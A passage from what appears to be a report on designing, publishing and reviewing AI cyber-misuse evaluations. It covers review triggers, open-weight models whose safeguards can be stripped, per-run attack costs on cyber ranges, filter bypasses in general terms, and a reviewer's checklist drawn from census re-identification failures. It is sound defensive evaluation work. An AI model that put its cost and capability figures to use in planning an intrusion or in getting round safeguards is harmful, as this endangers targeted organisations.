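The review date also depends on a trend that may change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizons it measured were doubling every eight months. An evaluator who relied on that figure would have scheduled a review for July 2026, three months after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. By February 2026, AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend too. Evaluators therefore also need a list of events that trigger an early review, starting with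 any new model or model version.

An open-weight release can change the access entry at once. AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models will match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. Because people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, such a release would raise the chance of access in the invented example from 4% to 100%, and the expected number of successes from 0.4 to 10.

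As tools get cheaper, a fixed budget buys more attempts. At developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An adversary with $1,000 could afford 11, 21 or 840 runs, respectively. But the cheapest model got less far into the attack, and 840 runs are little use if they all stop at the same obstacle. Evaluators should therefore update the budget, the number of attempts and the chance of success together.

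A new data source can make an old assumption wrong even if the model stays the same, just as a new commercial register can invalidate the assumptions behind a published census file. A leaked staff directory or network plan could give a cyberattacker information that the models in Zero Energy had to discover.

New evidence can also justify relaxing a restriction. If a developer improves its filter and recruited attackers then fail much more often, the developer may be able to offer legitimate users more help. A developer whose reviews could only add restrictions would repeat the mistake the Department of Health made with its abortion figures.

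### How much to publish

Outsiders can't correct a specification they haven't seen. The Census Bureau published its match rate, so Ruggles and Van Riper could object that the rate lacked a baseline. Because AISI disclosed its setup error, readers know that its result doesn't cover attackers starting from outside. Otherwise, they could easily have assumed that it did.

Some published details would help attackers, but the risk varies between entries. A real attacker learns almost nothing from reading that the assumed adversary has a chemistry degree and $10,000. A description of the routes that worked, or of the requests that got past a filter, might directly help an attacker. Excluded routes are harder to judge, because outside reviewers particularly need to know what was not tested, but an untested route may also be unprotected. Developers can often publish the category of an excluded route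 and give the details only to reviewers.

Costs and success rates fall in between. Reading that a model broke into a hardened network for $168 may encourage people to attempt an attack, but defenders need the same information to decide what to spend on protection. Constantin reports that after AISI published its results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Publishing seems right in this case, since the figures don't explain how to carry out an attack.

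A developer can publish the one-page form and keep a confidential annex for independent reviewers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can work. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended significantly on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

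Readers of that assessment know how much they have to take on trust, although they can't check it themselves. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the information was that it could speed up other AI developers, not that it would help someone carry out an attack. Developers should give a reason for each entry they withhold, because the right remedy depends on the reason. A regulator could safely see a commercial secret in confidence, but very few people should see a working method of attack. In some cases a developer could publish a range, as ONS did with its swapping rate for the 2021 census.

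### A reviewer's checklist

The reviewer should be someone who didn't design the test. Each question comes with a past failure or gap it would probably have caught.

| Question | Failure it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Does the specification cover attackers with different goals, and define success separately for each? | Marsh and colleagues calculated the risk for a database holder but not for a journalist. |
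| Could a recruiter find suitable participants from the skill entry alone? | Google's threshold for "low to medium resourced actors" leaves skill open. |
| What expertise can the adversary buy, and at what price today? | The ICO's 2012 intruder had no specialist skills, but Lermen and colleagues' agent now supplies some for a few dollars. |
| Has anyone searched for what outsiders already have? | The Massachusetts insurance commission overlooked a $20 voter list. |
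| Did testers try combining outputs that look safe separately? | The Census Bureau guarded its 2010 microdata closely but published tables from which people could rebuild records. |
| Did the evaluators fix the baseline and the success criterion before the test? | The Census Bureau announced a 46% match rate without estimating how many matches would occur by chance. |
| Do the results show separately the people who might gain most? | The national average in the 2010 census study hid a precision of 95% for the most exposed group. |
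| Did testers try as hard as a patient misuser would? | Some of Anthropic's early tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. |
| Did anyone compare the test environment with the form before the first run? | A setup error gave the models in Zero Energy extra starting access. |
| Did participants attempt every stage of the threat? | Many ONS volunteers stopped once they thought they had found someone. |
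| If nobody succeeded, how high could the true success rate still be? | Tudor and colleagues called identification without personal knowledge "virtually impossible" after a test with 18 people. |
| Is there evidence for each restriction as well as for each danger? | The Department of Health couldn't show how anyone would identify women from its abortion figures. |
| Which events would bring the review forward? | A review date based on AISI's eight-month doubling time would have come three months too late. |
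| Do the published results allow a comparison with the next test? | ONS's comparison of methods didn't give the share of correct claims for the 2021 tables. |
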